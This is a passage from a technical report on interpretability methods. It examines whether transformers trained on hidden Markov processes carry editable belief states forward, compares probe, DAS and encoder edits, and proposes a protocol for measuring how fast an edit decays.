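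Finally, the experimenter can learn the subspace from the results of interventions. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find coordinates that, when swapped between two sequences, produce the prediction implied by the donor's belief. DAS optimizes this effect directly, so success on the next token is expected. For a forgetting test, the experimenter should train DAS only on the prediction at the edited position. If DAS is also trained on later predictions, it could select directions because their effect fades at the expected rate.

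### Why the most accurate probe can make the worst edit

Emneby and colleagues compared these methods on the Mess3 transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained. They edited the activation at the final LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream before the output map. They started from one belief near each corner of the triangle and moved it towards each target on their grid in 20 steps. Their intervention loss is the average squared distance between the network's next-token probabilities after the edit and those that the target belief implies.

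| Method | Error in reading the belief | Intervention loss | Variance of activations along its directions | Angle to the DAS subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 89.8° |
| Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.7 | 0° |

The unregularised probe read the belief far more accurately than the others, but edits along its directions barely changed the output. Its intervention loss corresponds to a typical error of about 0.27 in each token's probability, compared with about 0.025 for the other two methods. The ridge probe differs from the unregularised one only by penalising large weights, yet it steered almost as well as DAS. The team also found this pattern for people's birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B.

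Testing the probes on fresh data would not have exposed the problem. When the team held out a fifth of the Mess3 data, the unregularised probe's reading error was still less than a tenth of the ridge probe's, and its edits still had no effect. The team also ran DAS on the seven directions that held more than 99.9% of the unregularised probe's squared weight, and found nothing in them that affected the output.

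The explanation lies in how regression sets the weights. Take the principal directions of the activations, which vary independently of one another in the data. With n examples and ridge penalty λ, the weight on each direction is

```
weight = (covariance with the belief) / (variance + λ/n)
```

Without the penalty, a direction that hardly varies can get a very large weight even if it covaries only slightly with the belief. Inverting the probe then makes this problem worse, because a tiny movement along that direction is enough to change the reading.

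Suppose the belief is scaled to have variance 1, and the network uses a direction that has variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with the belief. A second direction has a variance of one millionth and a covariance of 0.0004 with the belief, and it doesn't affect the output. The table shows how far an inverted probe moves the activation to raise the probe's reading by 1.

| Penalty λ/n | Weight on used direction | Weight on unused direction | Movement along used direction | Movement along unused direction |
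|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 400 | 0.000006 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 1.12 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.0004 | 2.22 | 0.002 |

Without a regularisation penalty, the probe explains 97% of the variation in the belief, but its edit causes almost no change along the direction the network uses. A penalty of 0.01 lowers the explained variation to 81% and produces an edit of about the right size. In the Mess3 network, one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the unregularised probe's squared weight. Variation this small may be just rounding error, since LayerNorm keeps one direction of its output constant.

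In the last row of the table, the penalty is too strong. It shrinks all the weights, and inverting small weights gives edits that are too large. This could explain why the intervention loss on Mess3 rises again beyond the best penalty, while the angle to the DAS subspace does not rise. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend fitting probes over a wide range of penalties and keeping the one with the lowest intervention loss. The usual practice is to keep the probe that reads the belief best on held-out data, which would have given the wrong probe for Mess3.

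An encoder avoids both problems because it fits each direction's average response to the belief. In the example, it moves the used direction by 0.9 and the unused one by 0.0004. *Beliefs in feedback* reports that fitting an encoder instead of inverting probes was crucial to successful edits.

Even DAS left some error on Mess3, and part of it is probably unavoidable at that site. After the final LayerNorm, a transformer normally applies only a linear map and a softmax. Moving the activation along a straight line changes the log-probabilities linearly (before normalization), but the correct probabilities themselves change linearly with the belief. Halfway between certainty in two Mess3 states, the correct probabilities are 0.443, 0.443 and 0.114. Averaging the log-probabilities of the two certain predictions and normalizing gives 0.420, 0.420 and 0.161. The squared error between the two results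 is 0.003, similar to the losses of ridge and DAS.

### Splicing in a counterfactual belief

The transformers in *Beliefs in feedback* had to track two hidden processes at once. The processes formed a loop, in which each one's token selected the parameters that the other used next. In the main experiment, one process was a version of Mess3 and the other a two-state process named fractal2. The edit replaced the belief about one of them with the belief from a donor sequence at the same position, and left the other belief alone. The score was

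```
share closed = 1 − KL(edited output ‖ target) / KL(unedited output ‖ target)
```

where the target is the exact Bayesian prediction for the new combination of beliefs. A score of 1 means that the edit produced the target exactly, and 0 means that it got no closer than doing nothing. The score is unreliable if the old and new beliefs imply nearly the same prediction, so the experiment excluded pairs whose predictions were less than 0.05 apart in total variation. That left 70–78% of the edits.

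The edits closed about 98% of the distance in the main experiment and at least 96.5% in every other loop except the two containing the simple nonunifilar source (SNS), a two-state process that emits token 1 only when it returns from its second state to its first. In one SNS loop, the edits closed 74% of the distance for the Mess3 belief and 90% for the SNS belief. In the other, they closed 69% for the SNS belief and −41% for the Mess3 belief, meaning that the Mess3 edit left the output farther from the target than it was without an edit.

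That last failure came partly from the edit also changing the other belief. Removing the component that overlapped with the encoding of the SNS belief raised the score from −41% to 14%, which is still poor. Overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because it was also substantial in loops where the edits worked. The paper leaves the cause open. One possible factor is that SNS beliefs can rule out a token completely, in which case KL heavily penalizes any probability the edited network still gives that token.

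Whatever the cause, an editing method that works on one process may not work on another, even with the same architecture. An experimenter who plans to use the ring or the unchanging coin as a control has to check the edits on each of those processes separately.

### When tokens say little about the state

X tested state averages on processes that differed only in how informative their tokens were. All had four hidden states, six tokens and the same transition probabilities. For each of three levels of informativeness, X trained five two-layer transformers until their prediction loss was within 0.02 nats per token of the exact filter's. X then grouped the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and replaced the activation at position 12 with the average of the cluster for a chosen state. The table gives the KL divergence from the prediction that would follow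 if the chosen state were certain to the network's output.

| Tokens | How often the exact filter's best guess of the state is right | No edit | Average for the chosen state | Average for a wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 56% | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Intermediate | 52% | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Uninformative | 38% | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

With informative or intermediate tokens, the right average moved the output towards the target and the wrong one did not. With uninformative tokens, both averages helped equally, so the improvement did not depend on which state the edit was meant to represent.

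X also swapped activations between real sequences, which avoids artificial averages. Donors from a different cluster changed the output more than donors from the same cluster, by 0.227 nats with informative tokens, 0.072 with intermediate ones and 0.002 with uninformative ones.

The networks in the last result may still have had a belief to edit. When tokens carry little information about the hidden state, the correct belief stays close to its long-run average whatever that state is, so the four state averages are nearly the same. An encoder fitted to exact beliefs could still extrapolate to more confident ones, but the network would then receive activations unlike any that occurred in training. A forgetting test is simpler to run on a process with informative tokens, where confident beliefs are common.

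Another reason not to rely on decoding is that a linear probe recovered the exact beliefs about as well from a transformer with random weights as from a trained one. With informative tokens, the average KL error was 0.032 nats for the untrained network and 0.029 for the trained one, and the two networks' results were almost identical with the other two kinds of token. A random network carries recent tokens forward in its activations, and in these processes a few recent tokens are enough to estimate the belief. A probe fitted directly to the last four tokens did at least as well as one fitted to the trained network's activations.

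X also estimated the transition probabilities from how activations moved between clusters. With informative tokens, the error was 0.114 nats for trained networks and 0.120 for untrained ones. Training made a clear difference only with intermediate tokens, where the error was 0.221 nats for trained networks and 0.271 for untrained ones. So even a decoded state that appears to follow the right rules can come from the architecture and the input alone.

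### Matching beliefs to positions

An edit can also appear to fail because the experimenter compares it with the prediction for the wrong position. In X's processes, the correct target includes no transition before the next token. With informative tokens, certainty in state 1 gives its most likely token a probability of 0.78, and wrongly adding a transition lowers this to 0.555. The KL divergence between the two targets is 0.18 nats for state 1 and 0.41 nats for state 4. The right state average missed its target by a mean of 0.323 nats, so a one-position mistake can be as large as the edit's real error.

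For Mess3, the next-token calculation must include the transition, so certainty in a state gives that state's own token a probability of 0.773. An experimenter who leaves out the transition will expect 0.85.

The experimenter can test each possible alignment on the unedited network by turning the exact beliefs into next-token predictions and comparing them with the network's output. A well-trained network's output should match the predictions from one alignment closely and those from the others noticeably worse.

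Following the belief to later tokens requires the same care. In the earlier two-state example, the correct log-odds gap is 2.56 after the first token and 1.53 after the second. If the experimenter compares the network's gap after the first token with the prediction for the second, a correct network will seem to forget too slowly. Donors should also come from the same position as the edit, because activations encode position as well as belief.

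### Checks before measuring decay

Emneby and colleagues and *Beliefs in feedback* both made their edits after the last layer, which is too late to affect any later token. An experimenter who edits an earlier layer, so that the edited belief can affect later tokens, has to refit the edit at that layer and repeat every check there.

The best edit to try first is the largest one, which replaces the whole activation with a donor's. If this doesn't move the output towards the donor's prediction, a more selective edit at the same place is unlikely to do better. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found that replacing the whole activation failed to do this in the early layers of a pretrained model, even though a probe could read the belief there. A second test is to write in the belief that the network already holds, which should change nothing. Methods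 that replace an activation with an average or with an encoder's output can fail this test, because they also erase whatever else the activation contained.

The edit must also be specific to its target. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained a small transformer on sequences from three Markov chains. The hidden quantity was the chain that produced each sequence. They averaged the activations for each chain, which gave three points that define a plane. They then replaced the part of the activation in this plane with random mixtures of the three averages, and compared the output with the prediction for a belief that weights the chains in the same proportions.

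| Edit | KL divergence from the target |
|---|---|
| None | 0.23 |
| Mixture of the three averages | 0.06 |
| Same plane, with the averages assigned to the wrong chains | 0.20 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0.22 |

The edit therefore had to find the right plane and also place each belief at the right point within it. Yan and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the network merely picks the most likely chain. Predicting from that chain alone gave a KL divergence of 0.09, worse than the mixture edit, and the difference was largest for evenly divided beliefs.

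Their experiments also show that the current token can contaminate an edit. When they looked for the three points without using chain labels, the edits worked as well as before only if they first removed the effect of the current token. Otherwise, the KL divergence rose to 0.09. The risk is greater in Mess3, where the current token and the belief are closely related. An edit made from averages or directions that mix the two could change which token the network appears to have just seen.

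Edits of several sizes show whether the output changes smoothly with the belief. *Beliefs in feedback* moved beliefs towards the donor's in eight equal steps. At every step, the edit closed between 81% and 99% of the distance to the correct prediction for that intermediate belief. At the halfway point, the output was at least 16 times closer in KL to the halfway prediction than to the prediction for either the original or the donor's belief. Small edits matter especially for a forgetting test because the gap between the edited and unedited beliefs soon shrinks. If the output doesn't respond correctly to a small edit, the experimenter can't trust it to show the small difference that remains after a large one.

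Most of the intermediate beliefs in that experiment, and many of the targets on the Mess3 grid, are not produced by any token sequence. A network that had only memorized predictions for familiar beliefs would not be expected to get these right, so success is good evidence that the network being tested uses the belief as a continuous quantity. Failure is harder to interpret, because the edit may have pushed the activation into a region never encountered in training. X warns that state averages can also fall in such regions. If edits to familiar beliefs pass all the other checks and only edits to unfamiliar ones fail, the experimenter can still run the forgetting test with beliefs taken from donor sequences.

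## Whether an edit can reach later tokens in a transformer

An edit at position t can reach position t + 1 only through attention in a higher layer. An edit made after the last attention layer therefore always disappears after one token, even if it passes every check at position t and however closely the network follows Bayes' theorem, so its disappearance is not evidence about forgetting.

This holds only if the experimenter supplies the later tokens. When a network generates its own text, even an edit after the last layer can change which token it samples, and every later position can then attend to that token. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) calls the text the exterior and the network's activations the interior. Only the interior is the network's memory, and a forgetting test measures the interior.

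Even when attention can carry the edit, later positions may recompute the belief from the original tokens instead. Updating an edited belief one token at a time also takes one layer per token. If the edit is made at position t after layer 1, position t + 1 can read it in layer 2, position t + 2 can read that result in layer 3, and so on. The four-layer transformers of Shai and colleagues could therefore make at most three successive updates to an edited belief. Later positions can also attend to position t directly, but then they have to apply several updates at once.

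A transformer can compute exact beliefs without updating them one token at a time. Dai and colleagues describe a construction that combines the updates in a binary tree, so the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the sequence length. For example, a three-layer network could find the exact belief at each of eight positions. Layer 1 combines each token's matrix with the one before it, layer 2 combines each result with the result two positions back, and layer 3 does the same with the result four positions back.

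After layer 2, position 4 of this network holds the belief given the first four tokens. If an experimenter edits it there, position 8 reads the edited belief in layer 3 and correctly updates it on tokens 5 to 8. Positions 5, 6 and 7 read positions 1, 2 and 3 instead, so the edit doesn't affect them. The edit therefore seems to disappear for three tokens before its effect shows up at position 8, even though the network's predictions are exactly Bayesian.

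The edit therefore has to be made at a layer early enough for attention to pass it on to later tokens, but late enough for the network to have computed a belief. Dai and colleagues found that even replacing the whole activation can fail when the layer is too early.

### One-layer networks add up separate contributions

In a one-layer transformer, no layer satisfies both requirements, because the belief appears only after attention and there is no later attention to pass it on. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out how such networks still predict Mess3 well. They trained a separate one-layer transformer on about 15 million tokens for each setting of x and α, and recorded its activations on every sequence of up to ten tokens.

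Attention in these networks adds up one contribution per token. A single head can read each earlier token and weight it, but it cannot work out how two tokens jointly change the belief. The natural approximation starts from the long-run distribution π and adds a correction for each token as if it were the only one observed:

```
π + Σ_s [ P(state at d | token s alone) − π ]
```

In Mess3, what a token reveals about the state at its own position is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each later step, so a token n positions back contributes (1 − 3x)ⁿ times what it contributed on arrival.

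The trained networks matched this formula closely. At x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, attention weights fell approximately as 0.55ⁿ and hardly depended on which tokens occurred. The vectors that attention added pointed in three directions, one per token, like the corners of the belief triangle. The MLP then transformed their sum into the correct belief separately at each position.

The formula also predicts that a single head should fail when x is above 1/3. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, so contributions have to alternate in sign, which one head cannot do because attention weights cannot be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues found that one-head networks predicted these processes worse. Networks with two heads used one for even distances and the other, with reversed vectors, for odd distances.

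The weights follow the mixing rate of the hidden chain, which can differ greatly from the filter's forgetting rate. The table compares the sequences 0, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 0, which differ only in their first token. Each entry is the total-variation distance between the two beliefs, or the same measure applied to the two attention sums.

| Setting | Quantity | After token 1 | After token 2 | After token 3 |
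|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.15, α = 0.6 | Attention sum | 0.400 | 0.220 | 0.121 |
| x = 0.15, α = 0.6 | Exact belief | 0.400 | 0.222 | 0.093 |
| x = 0.05, α = 0.85 | Attention sum | 0.775 | 0.659 | 0.560 |
| x = 0.05, α = 0.85 | Exact belief | 0.775 | 0.382 | 0.054 |

With moderately informative tokens, the sum and the exact belief nearly agree. With clearer tokens, the sum keeps a gap that has almost disappeared in the exact filter, and the MLP has to remove the difference. After three 0s at the second setting, the sum gives state 0 a "probability" of 1.66. This may partly explain why the formula fits best for α between 0.2 and 0.6. Estimating the forgetting rate from the attention weights at the second setting would give 0.85, but the correct value is between 0.19 and 0.27.

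The comparison also shows why changing a token is not a substitute for editing a belief. If the MLP computes each belief correctly, changing the first token affects later beliefs by an amount that fades exactly as it should. But no position uses another position's belief, so editing the belief at the first position would have no effect on the second.

If an experimenter changed the vector that enters the attention layer at position t to represent an unusually strong version of some token, the edit should affect later positions in these networks. Those positions would add the changed contribution with the usual weights. Because the weights fall geometrically, the sum at each position (measured from π) equals 1 − 3x times the previous sum plus the new token's contribution, so the edit's effect would fade much as the effect of an edited belief should. But this edit changes the evidence that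 the network receives, so the result would not show that the network carries a belief.

### Networks that resemble window predictors

Dai and colleagues found a similar mechanism in a one-layer, one-head transformer trained on a single three-state HMM. Its attention concentrated on a few recent tokens. A linear probe applied after attention could recover those tokens, and the network's output map almost equalled the best linear predictor from the last eight tokens. The match improved as they lengthened the predictor's window, up to about six tokens.

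The attention window widened when tokens became noisier, as one would expect. It also widened when transitions became more random, which the paper attributes to slower mixing. But in the paper's own four-state processes, more random transitions make mixing faster. Raising the normalized transition entropy from 0.25 to 0.75 lowers the mixing rate from 0.9 to 0.5, where a lower rate means faster mixing. The window's width therefore didn't simply follow the mixing time.

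The evidence for pretrained language models is less direct, because they have to learn the process from the prompt. Dai and colleagues compared 12 models with candidate algorithms on 75 HMMs, and no single algorithm matched the models everywhere. On a process with slow mixing and noisy tokens, a linear predictor from a short window came closest, and the predictions of one model, Qwen3-1.7B, had converged to it by position 64. Another candidate was a spectral method, which estimates update matrices from the prompt and applies them recursively, as a filter would. Interventions based on its state changed Qwen's output less than interventions based on the window predictor.

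The same team also tested directly where Qwen stores the belief behind a prediction. They ran the model on two sequences, copied the residual stream at one layer from the first run into the second over several consecutive positions, and checked whether the second run's prediction at position t switched to match the first's. The copied positions ended at t in one version and at t − 1 in the other, where the change could reach position t only through attention. They repeated this at every layer for nine processes.

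| Positions replaced | Window ends at the current token | Window ends one token earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost complete switch | Almost no effect |
| 2 | Slightly stronger | Some effect |
| 4 to 6 | Stronger still | Often enough to transfer the donor's belief when tokens are noisy |

When windows excluded the current token, longer ones had a larger effect. This increase was greatest in later layers, at later positions and with noisy tokens.

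A single earlier position has a weak effect, as one would expect if the network doesn't pass its belief from each position to the next. But if each token nearly identifies the state, a correct filter also forgets an edit after one token, so the result can't distinguish a network that passes its belief forward from one that doesn't. The result is more informative when tokens are noisy, because a correct filter then retains more of the edit. In the two-state example, between a half and two thirds of the total-variation gap remains in a correct filter one token after an edit from 0.2 to 0.9.

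The test does not rule out some effect of an edit on later tokens. It scored only whether the most likely token switched, so it could miss a smaller change in the probabilities. It also replaced only one layer at a time, so position t might already have read the original belief at t − 1 in a lower layer.

The success of edits over longer windows is also ambiguous. Replacing six positions replaces both any beliefs stored there and the network's record of the six tokens, so the edit would affect a window predictor as well as a network that stores its belief across several positions.

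### Why a short window predicts almost as well as a belief

Filter stability allows a network to predict almost perfectly without ever carrying a belief forward. A predictor that uses only the last M tokens can do no better than run the filter over those tokens, starting from the distribution it would expect without any earlier evidence. This prior is wrong, but a stable filter forgets it. Akman and colleagues use this argument to bound the error of transformers with a limited context.

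Their bound based on Dobrushin coefficients isn't useful for Mess3 at the standard setting, but they also prove a useful one. For a stationary and ergodic process, it compares predictions from a window of M tokens with predictions from the full history. The average total-variation distance between the two is at most the square root of half the extra loss, which is the increase in average prediction loss, in nats, from using the window instead of the full history.

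The table gives the extra loss for the best possible window predictors. The two-state process has switching probability 0.1 and token accuracy 0.8, and Mess3 has x = 0.05 and α = 0.85.

| Tokens in the window | Extra loss, two states (nats per token) | Extra loss, Mess3 (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.062 | 0.308 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.008 |

Predictions based on only the last three tokens differ from the exact filter's by at most about 0.04 on average in the two-state process and 0.06 in Mess3. X accepted networks whose loss was within 0.02 nats per token of the exact filter's. In the two-state process, a predictor that uses only the last two tokens would easily meet that threshold. The faster a correct filter forgets, the less carrying a belief improves a network's predictions, so training on these processes does little to make the network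 learn to carry one.

Akman and colleagues also construct a transformer for a window of M tokens. It has M layers that each copy one token to the last position, and a final layer that works like a lookup table from windows to predictions. For Mess3 with a ten-token window, the table has 59,049 entries. The network can approximate the exact filter arbitrarily closely if the window is long enough. But the belief exists only in the network's final output, so an edit to it cannot reach any later token.

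Filter stability doesn't require fast mixing. In one example, the hidden state moves around a fixed cycle and so never mixes. Noisy tokens still reveal its position in the cycle, so the filter is stable and a long enough window suffices.

A process with an unstable filter is a better test of memory. In the ring with occasional identifying tokens, a model cannot predict the next identifying token from a window that contains none. Each token identifies the state with probability 0.1, so a ten-token window contains no identifying token 35% of the time, and a 50-token window 0.5% of the time. A transformer trained on this process has to use distant information, but it might do so by attending to the last identifying token and counting the moves since then, so good predictions do not show that it passes a belief along.

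### How prompts fade in language models

Xiang measured something close to a forgetting curve on ordinary text. He ran three sizes of Pythia and two of Qwen2.5 on pairs of different prompts, each followed by the same human-written continuation, and tracked the difference between the two runs' residual streams. The second prompt was either the first with one word changed, a paraphrase of it, a French translation of it, or a completely different text, with 100 pairs of each kind.

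The difference fell roughly as a power of the distance t from the prompt. The table gives the exponent for the 12-layer Pythia-160m, averaged over the four kinds of pair. An exponent of 1 means the difference is inversely proportional to t, and a smaller exponent means it fades more slowly.

| Layer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
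| 6 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 11 | 0.36 | 0.66 |

This is far slower than the fading in the HMMs considered so far. With an exponent of 0.6, a difference measured ten tokens after the prompt takes about 21,500 tokens to fall to 1% of its size. In the two-state process, a typical belief gap shrinks by the same proportion in about six tokens.

Much of this pattern comes from the architecture. A prompt occupies a fixed number of positions while the context keeps growing, so under uniform attention the prompt's share of attention falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the context length. Xiang calls this dilution. It occurs even in networks with random weights, where the effect of changing the prompt also faded approximately as a power law. A fading edit therefore doesn't by itself show that the network is doing inference.

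In a short context, dilution can look like mixing. If an experimenter edits the first of ten positions and attention is uniform, the edited position's share of attention falls from one half at position 2 to one tenth at position 10, a factor of 5. Mixing that multiplies the gap between the edited and unedited beliefs by 0.85 per token would shrink it by a factor of 3.7 over the same eight steps. The exact Mess3 filter would typically shrink it by a factor of more than 30,000.

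Xiang distinguishes two ways a prompt can affect a later position. The position can read the prompt directly, or it can read intermediate tokens whose activations already carry information about the prompt. Xiang calls the second route relay, and a network that updated its belief token by token would depend on it. Relay is impossible in layer 1 because the continuation's embeddings don't depend on the prompt. In Pythia-160m, training suppressed relay in the higher layers within about the first billion tokens. This suggests that the model learned to rely less on the route a carried belief would take, though the evidence concerns prompts in ordinary text, not beliefs about a known process.

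The paper also proves that prompt differences must eventually disappear in transformers with softmax attention, bounded attention scores and activations that stay away from zero before normalization. The difference at distance t is at most a constant times (L + ln t)^(L−1)/t, where L is the number of layers. The proof relies on the limited amount that a fixed set of positions can contribute to each attention average, so it also covers an edit at a single position. Such a transformer therefore cannot keep an edit forever, although the exact filter for the noise-free ring does.

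That limit hardly matters for the controls in this report. The bound becomes informative only when the continuation is much longer than the prompt length times a factor that depends on the spread of the attention scores. In the trained Pythia-160m, this factor was at least ten million in the layers where it could be estimated. If a transformer loses an edit that it should keep over tens of tokens, the theorem therefore does not explain the loss.

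Experimenters also cannot calculate a correct forgetting rate for ordinary text the way they can for Mess3. Xiang cites a 2017 paper by Lin and Tegmark, which found that the mutual information between distant parts of a text falls as a power law. In a finite HMM whose chain mixes, mutual information must instead fall exponentially, because distant tokens are related only through the hidden state, and that connection weakens by at least a fixed factor per step in the long run. A large HMM could imitate a power law over a limited range, but nobody knows the transition and emission probabilities needed to run the exact filter. Prompt differences are also distances between activations, which mix the network's beliefs with everything else they encode about the prompt.

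### Designs that let an edit travel

An experimenter can make an edit more likely to reach later tokens by changing more of the transformer or by using another architecture. Success would mean something different in each design.

| What the experimenter edits | Route to later tokens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One position, one layer | Attention in higher layers | Later positions can ignore it and use the tokens |
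| One position, all layers | Attention in every layer | The same |
| A window of past positions | Attention to any of them | The edit also replaces the record of recent tokens |
| All past positions and layers | Everything the network knows about the past | This is the same as supplying another history |
| The state of a recurrent network | The next state update | Every part of the state must change |
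| The state of a state-space model | A linear state update | The state may fade at the same rate whatever the tokens are |
| The input to a learned latent predictor | The predictor's own updates | The transformer does not use the predictor |

Editing all layers at position t covers every direct route from t to later positions. If the network carries its belief forward from one position to the next, later predictions should follow from the edited belief. If it instead recomputes its beliefs from the tokens, the edit should do little more than make the token at t look like a different one.

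If an experimenter replaces every past activation with a donor's, the network gives exactly the predictions it would have given after reading the donor sequence and the same later tokens. The difference between these and the original predictions should fade as the exact filter requires in any network that predicts well, whether or not it carries beliefs, so the fading is not evidence that it does. The result is still a useful reference for how large an effect a complete change of history has at each later token. The experimenter can then replace fewer positions and measure how much of that effect remains.

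After editing position t, the experimenter can also stop later positions from attending to anything before t, so that all information about the past has to come from the edited position. If the predictions then follow the edited path, the activation at t contains a belief that the network can update. Failure would be hard to interpret, since an ordinary transformer was not trained under this restriction. Applying the restriction at random positions during training would make the test fairer, but the result would then apply only to networks trained that way.

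The test is simpler in a recurrent network because the network has no access to old tokens. It computes each new state from the previous state and the new token, so an edit to the whole state must either affect the next state or be lost in the update. Researchers have found linear belief geometry in recurrent networks as well as in transformers, as Piotrowski and colleagues note. If a network has several recurrent layers, each layer has its own state, and editing one leaves the old belief in the others. The experimenter can start by replacing every layer's state with a donor's and then narrow the edit to the part that represents the belief.

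An edit also fades differently in the two architectures. A recurrent network replaces its state at every token. In a transformer, the edited vector at position t stays in memory unchanged, and the edit fades when later positions draw on that vector less.

State-space models also carry a state forward, but their updates are linear in that state. If the update matrix is the same for every token, later tokens add the same amount to the edited and unedited states, so the gap between the two shrinks in the same way whatever those tokens are. The attention sum in the one-layer Mess3 transformers follows a rule of this form, with a factor of 1 − 3x. A state-space model with a fixed update matrix would need a nonlinear output layer to turn its state into correct beliefs.

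A model whose update matrix depends on the token could represent the filter exactly, because the unnormalized belief follows a linear rule, ρ′ = ρT⁽ᶻ⁾, and the output layer can normalize it. But many practical state-space models use only diagonal update matrices. A single layer of that kind cannot reproduce the Mess3 updates, because the order of tokens matters in Mess3 and diagonal matrices give the same product in any order.

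Another approach trains a transformer together with a small network that predicts the activation at position t + 1 from the activation at position t and the next token. This encourages the transformer to put everything needed for the next update into a single vector. An experimenter can then edit that vector, apply the small network repeatedly, and compare the decoded beliefs with the exact sequence of beliefs.

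The test would show whether the small network had learned the filter's update rule, but not whether the transformer carries the edited belief, because the transformer still computes position t + 1 by attention over all earlier positions. To test that, the experimenter would have to make the same edit in the transformer and compare the two paths.

### Edits reapplied at every token

Some experiments reapply an edit at each token, as a 2026 study of Bayesian fine-tuning did over 32 tokens. This can show that the edit steers the network's output throughout a passage, but it cannot measure how fast the network forgets. Each position shows the value just written there, so a network with no memory of earlier edits looks as persistent as one that never forgets.

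Adding a fixed shift instead of writing a fixed value does not solve the problem. Suppose an edit at every token adds 1 to the log-odds of state 1. In a network that carries nothing forward, the edited and unedited runs differ by 1 at every token. In a correct filter for the two-state process, some of each shift remains when the next arrives, so the gap levels off at roughly 2. In a network that never forgets, the gap reaches 32 after 32 tokens. But a gap of 2 could also come from a network that carries nothing forward and responds to each edit twice as strongly as intended.

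After a single edit, the correct filter for this process would typically have less than a hundred-billionth of the original gap left 32 tokens later. A steady effect at that distance therefore comes almost entirely from the most recent edits. To measure forgetting, the experimenter has to stop editing and follow the gap from the last edited token, with the same later tokens in both runs. After several edits, the exact calculation should start from the belief they jointly produced at that token, which may be more extreme than the value any one of them was meant to install.

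## Measuring the decay and judging the result

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tracked a single belief edit over many tokens and compared its decay with the exact filter's. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* scores its edits only at the last token and does not test whether they affect later predictions. The protocol below is therefore a proposal, although researchers have already tried most of its parts separately.

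Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, came closest to following one edit through time. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter language models to track a state through a list of moves, writing a trace of the state after each move. They then flipped one hidden bit of a written state in the activations, without altering the text. With a correct trace up to that point, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another. Random edits in the same number of dimensions had this effect in about 2% of cases. When the model wrote its own trace under the second set of rules, each of the next three states matched the edit's consequences in about 86% of cases.

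The moves are deterministic and never merge two states, so a correct updater would keep this edit forever. But the model wrote each new state into its text and could read it at later steps. The 86% therefore does not show how long activations alone preserve an edit.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) checked the size of an edit's effect against Bayes' theorem. Adding belief in fixed units to a transformer's representation of a hidden common cause changed its predictions about two unobserved variables together more than its predictions about one. The ratio of these changes was close to the ratio given by Bayesian inference. A forgetting test needs the same kind of numerical target for each successive token.

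### The protocol

1. Choose processes whose mixing and forgetting rates differ, and calculate both rates.
2. Train a network whose predictions on ordinary sequences match the exact filter's, and find an edit that passes the checks at the edited position.
3. Before running any continuation, calculate the exact edited and unedited paths, and fix the distance, the averages and the range of tokens to analyse.
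4. Edit once, then stop editing.
5. Feed the same continuations to the edited network and to an unedited copy.
6. At every later position, record each copy's decoded belief and its full next-token distribution.
7. Compare the measured gap with the exact gap on each continuation.
8. Fit a rate last, to the measured and exact gaps over the same tokens.

The experimenter needs both recordings in step 6 because a probe can read directions that the network ignores. In the two-state process with switching probability 0.1 and token accuracy 0.8, the predicted probability of token 1 is 0.26 plus 0.48 times the belief in state 1, so the experimenter can also calculate the belief from the prediction, without the probe. Recording the full distribution matters because it can show changes that the most likely answer misses. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), replacing the activation at one position of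 a language model barely changed how often its answer flipped, but clearly shifted the margin between the possible answers.

Comparing paths before comparing rates removes most of the variation between sequences. A rate fitted to one short sequence would not be very informative, but the exact path is available for every continuation.

A simple comparison is to plot the measured gap against the exact gap at each position, with one point per continuation, and fit a line through the origin. Both gaps should keep their signs. A correct updater gives a slope of 1 at every position. A slope that starts at 1 and falls to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 indicates that at every step the network loses half of what it should keep. A slope that falls to 0.5 after one token and stays roughly there suggests a single loss, perhaps because the next position relied partly on the edited belief and partly on the original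 tokens.

The fitted rate should also be compared with the exact filter's rate on the same tokens. For an edit from 0.2 to 0.9 followed by tokens 1, 1 and 2, the edit's effect in the exact filter shrinks by an average factor of 0.57 per token. A correct network would therefore seem to forget too slowly if compared with the long-run rate of 0.45.

### How many tokens are usable

Suppose an edit creates a total-variation gap of 1, and the experimenter can measure gaps down to 0.02. At a forgetting rate of r, the gap stays measurable for ln(0.02)/ln(r) tokens, which is about five tokens at a rate of 0.45 and about seventeen at 0.8. The limit of 0.02 is realistic, because the Mess3 probe of Shai and colleagues had a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02. With the same parameters, Mess3 has a forgetting rate of 0.19 to 0.27, so the gap is measurable for only two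 or three tokens. This makes Mess3, the most popular test process, a poor choice for fitting a rate.

The table varies only how informative the tokens are in the two-state process with switching probability 0.1, so the mixing rate stays the same. The last column shows how much a perfect predictor lowers its loss by using earlier tokens, and so how strongly training rewards a network for tracking the state.

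| Token accuracy | Mixing rate | Forgetting rate | Usable tokens | Loss saved (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 15 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 9 | 0.016 |
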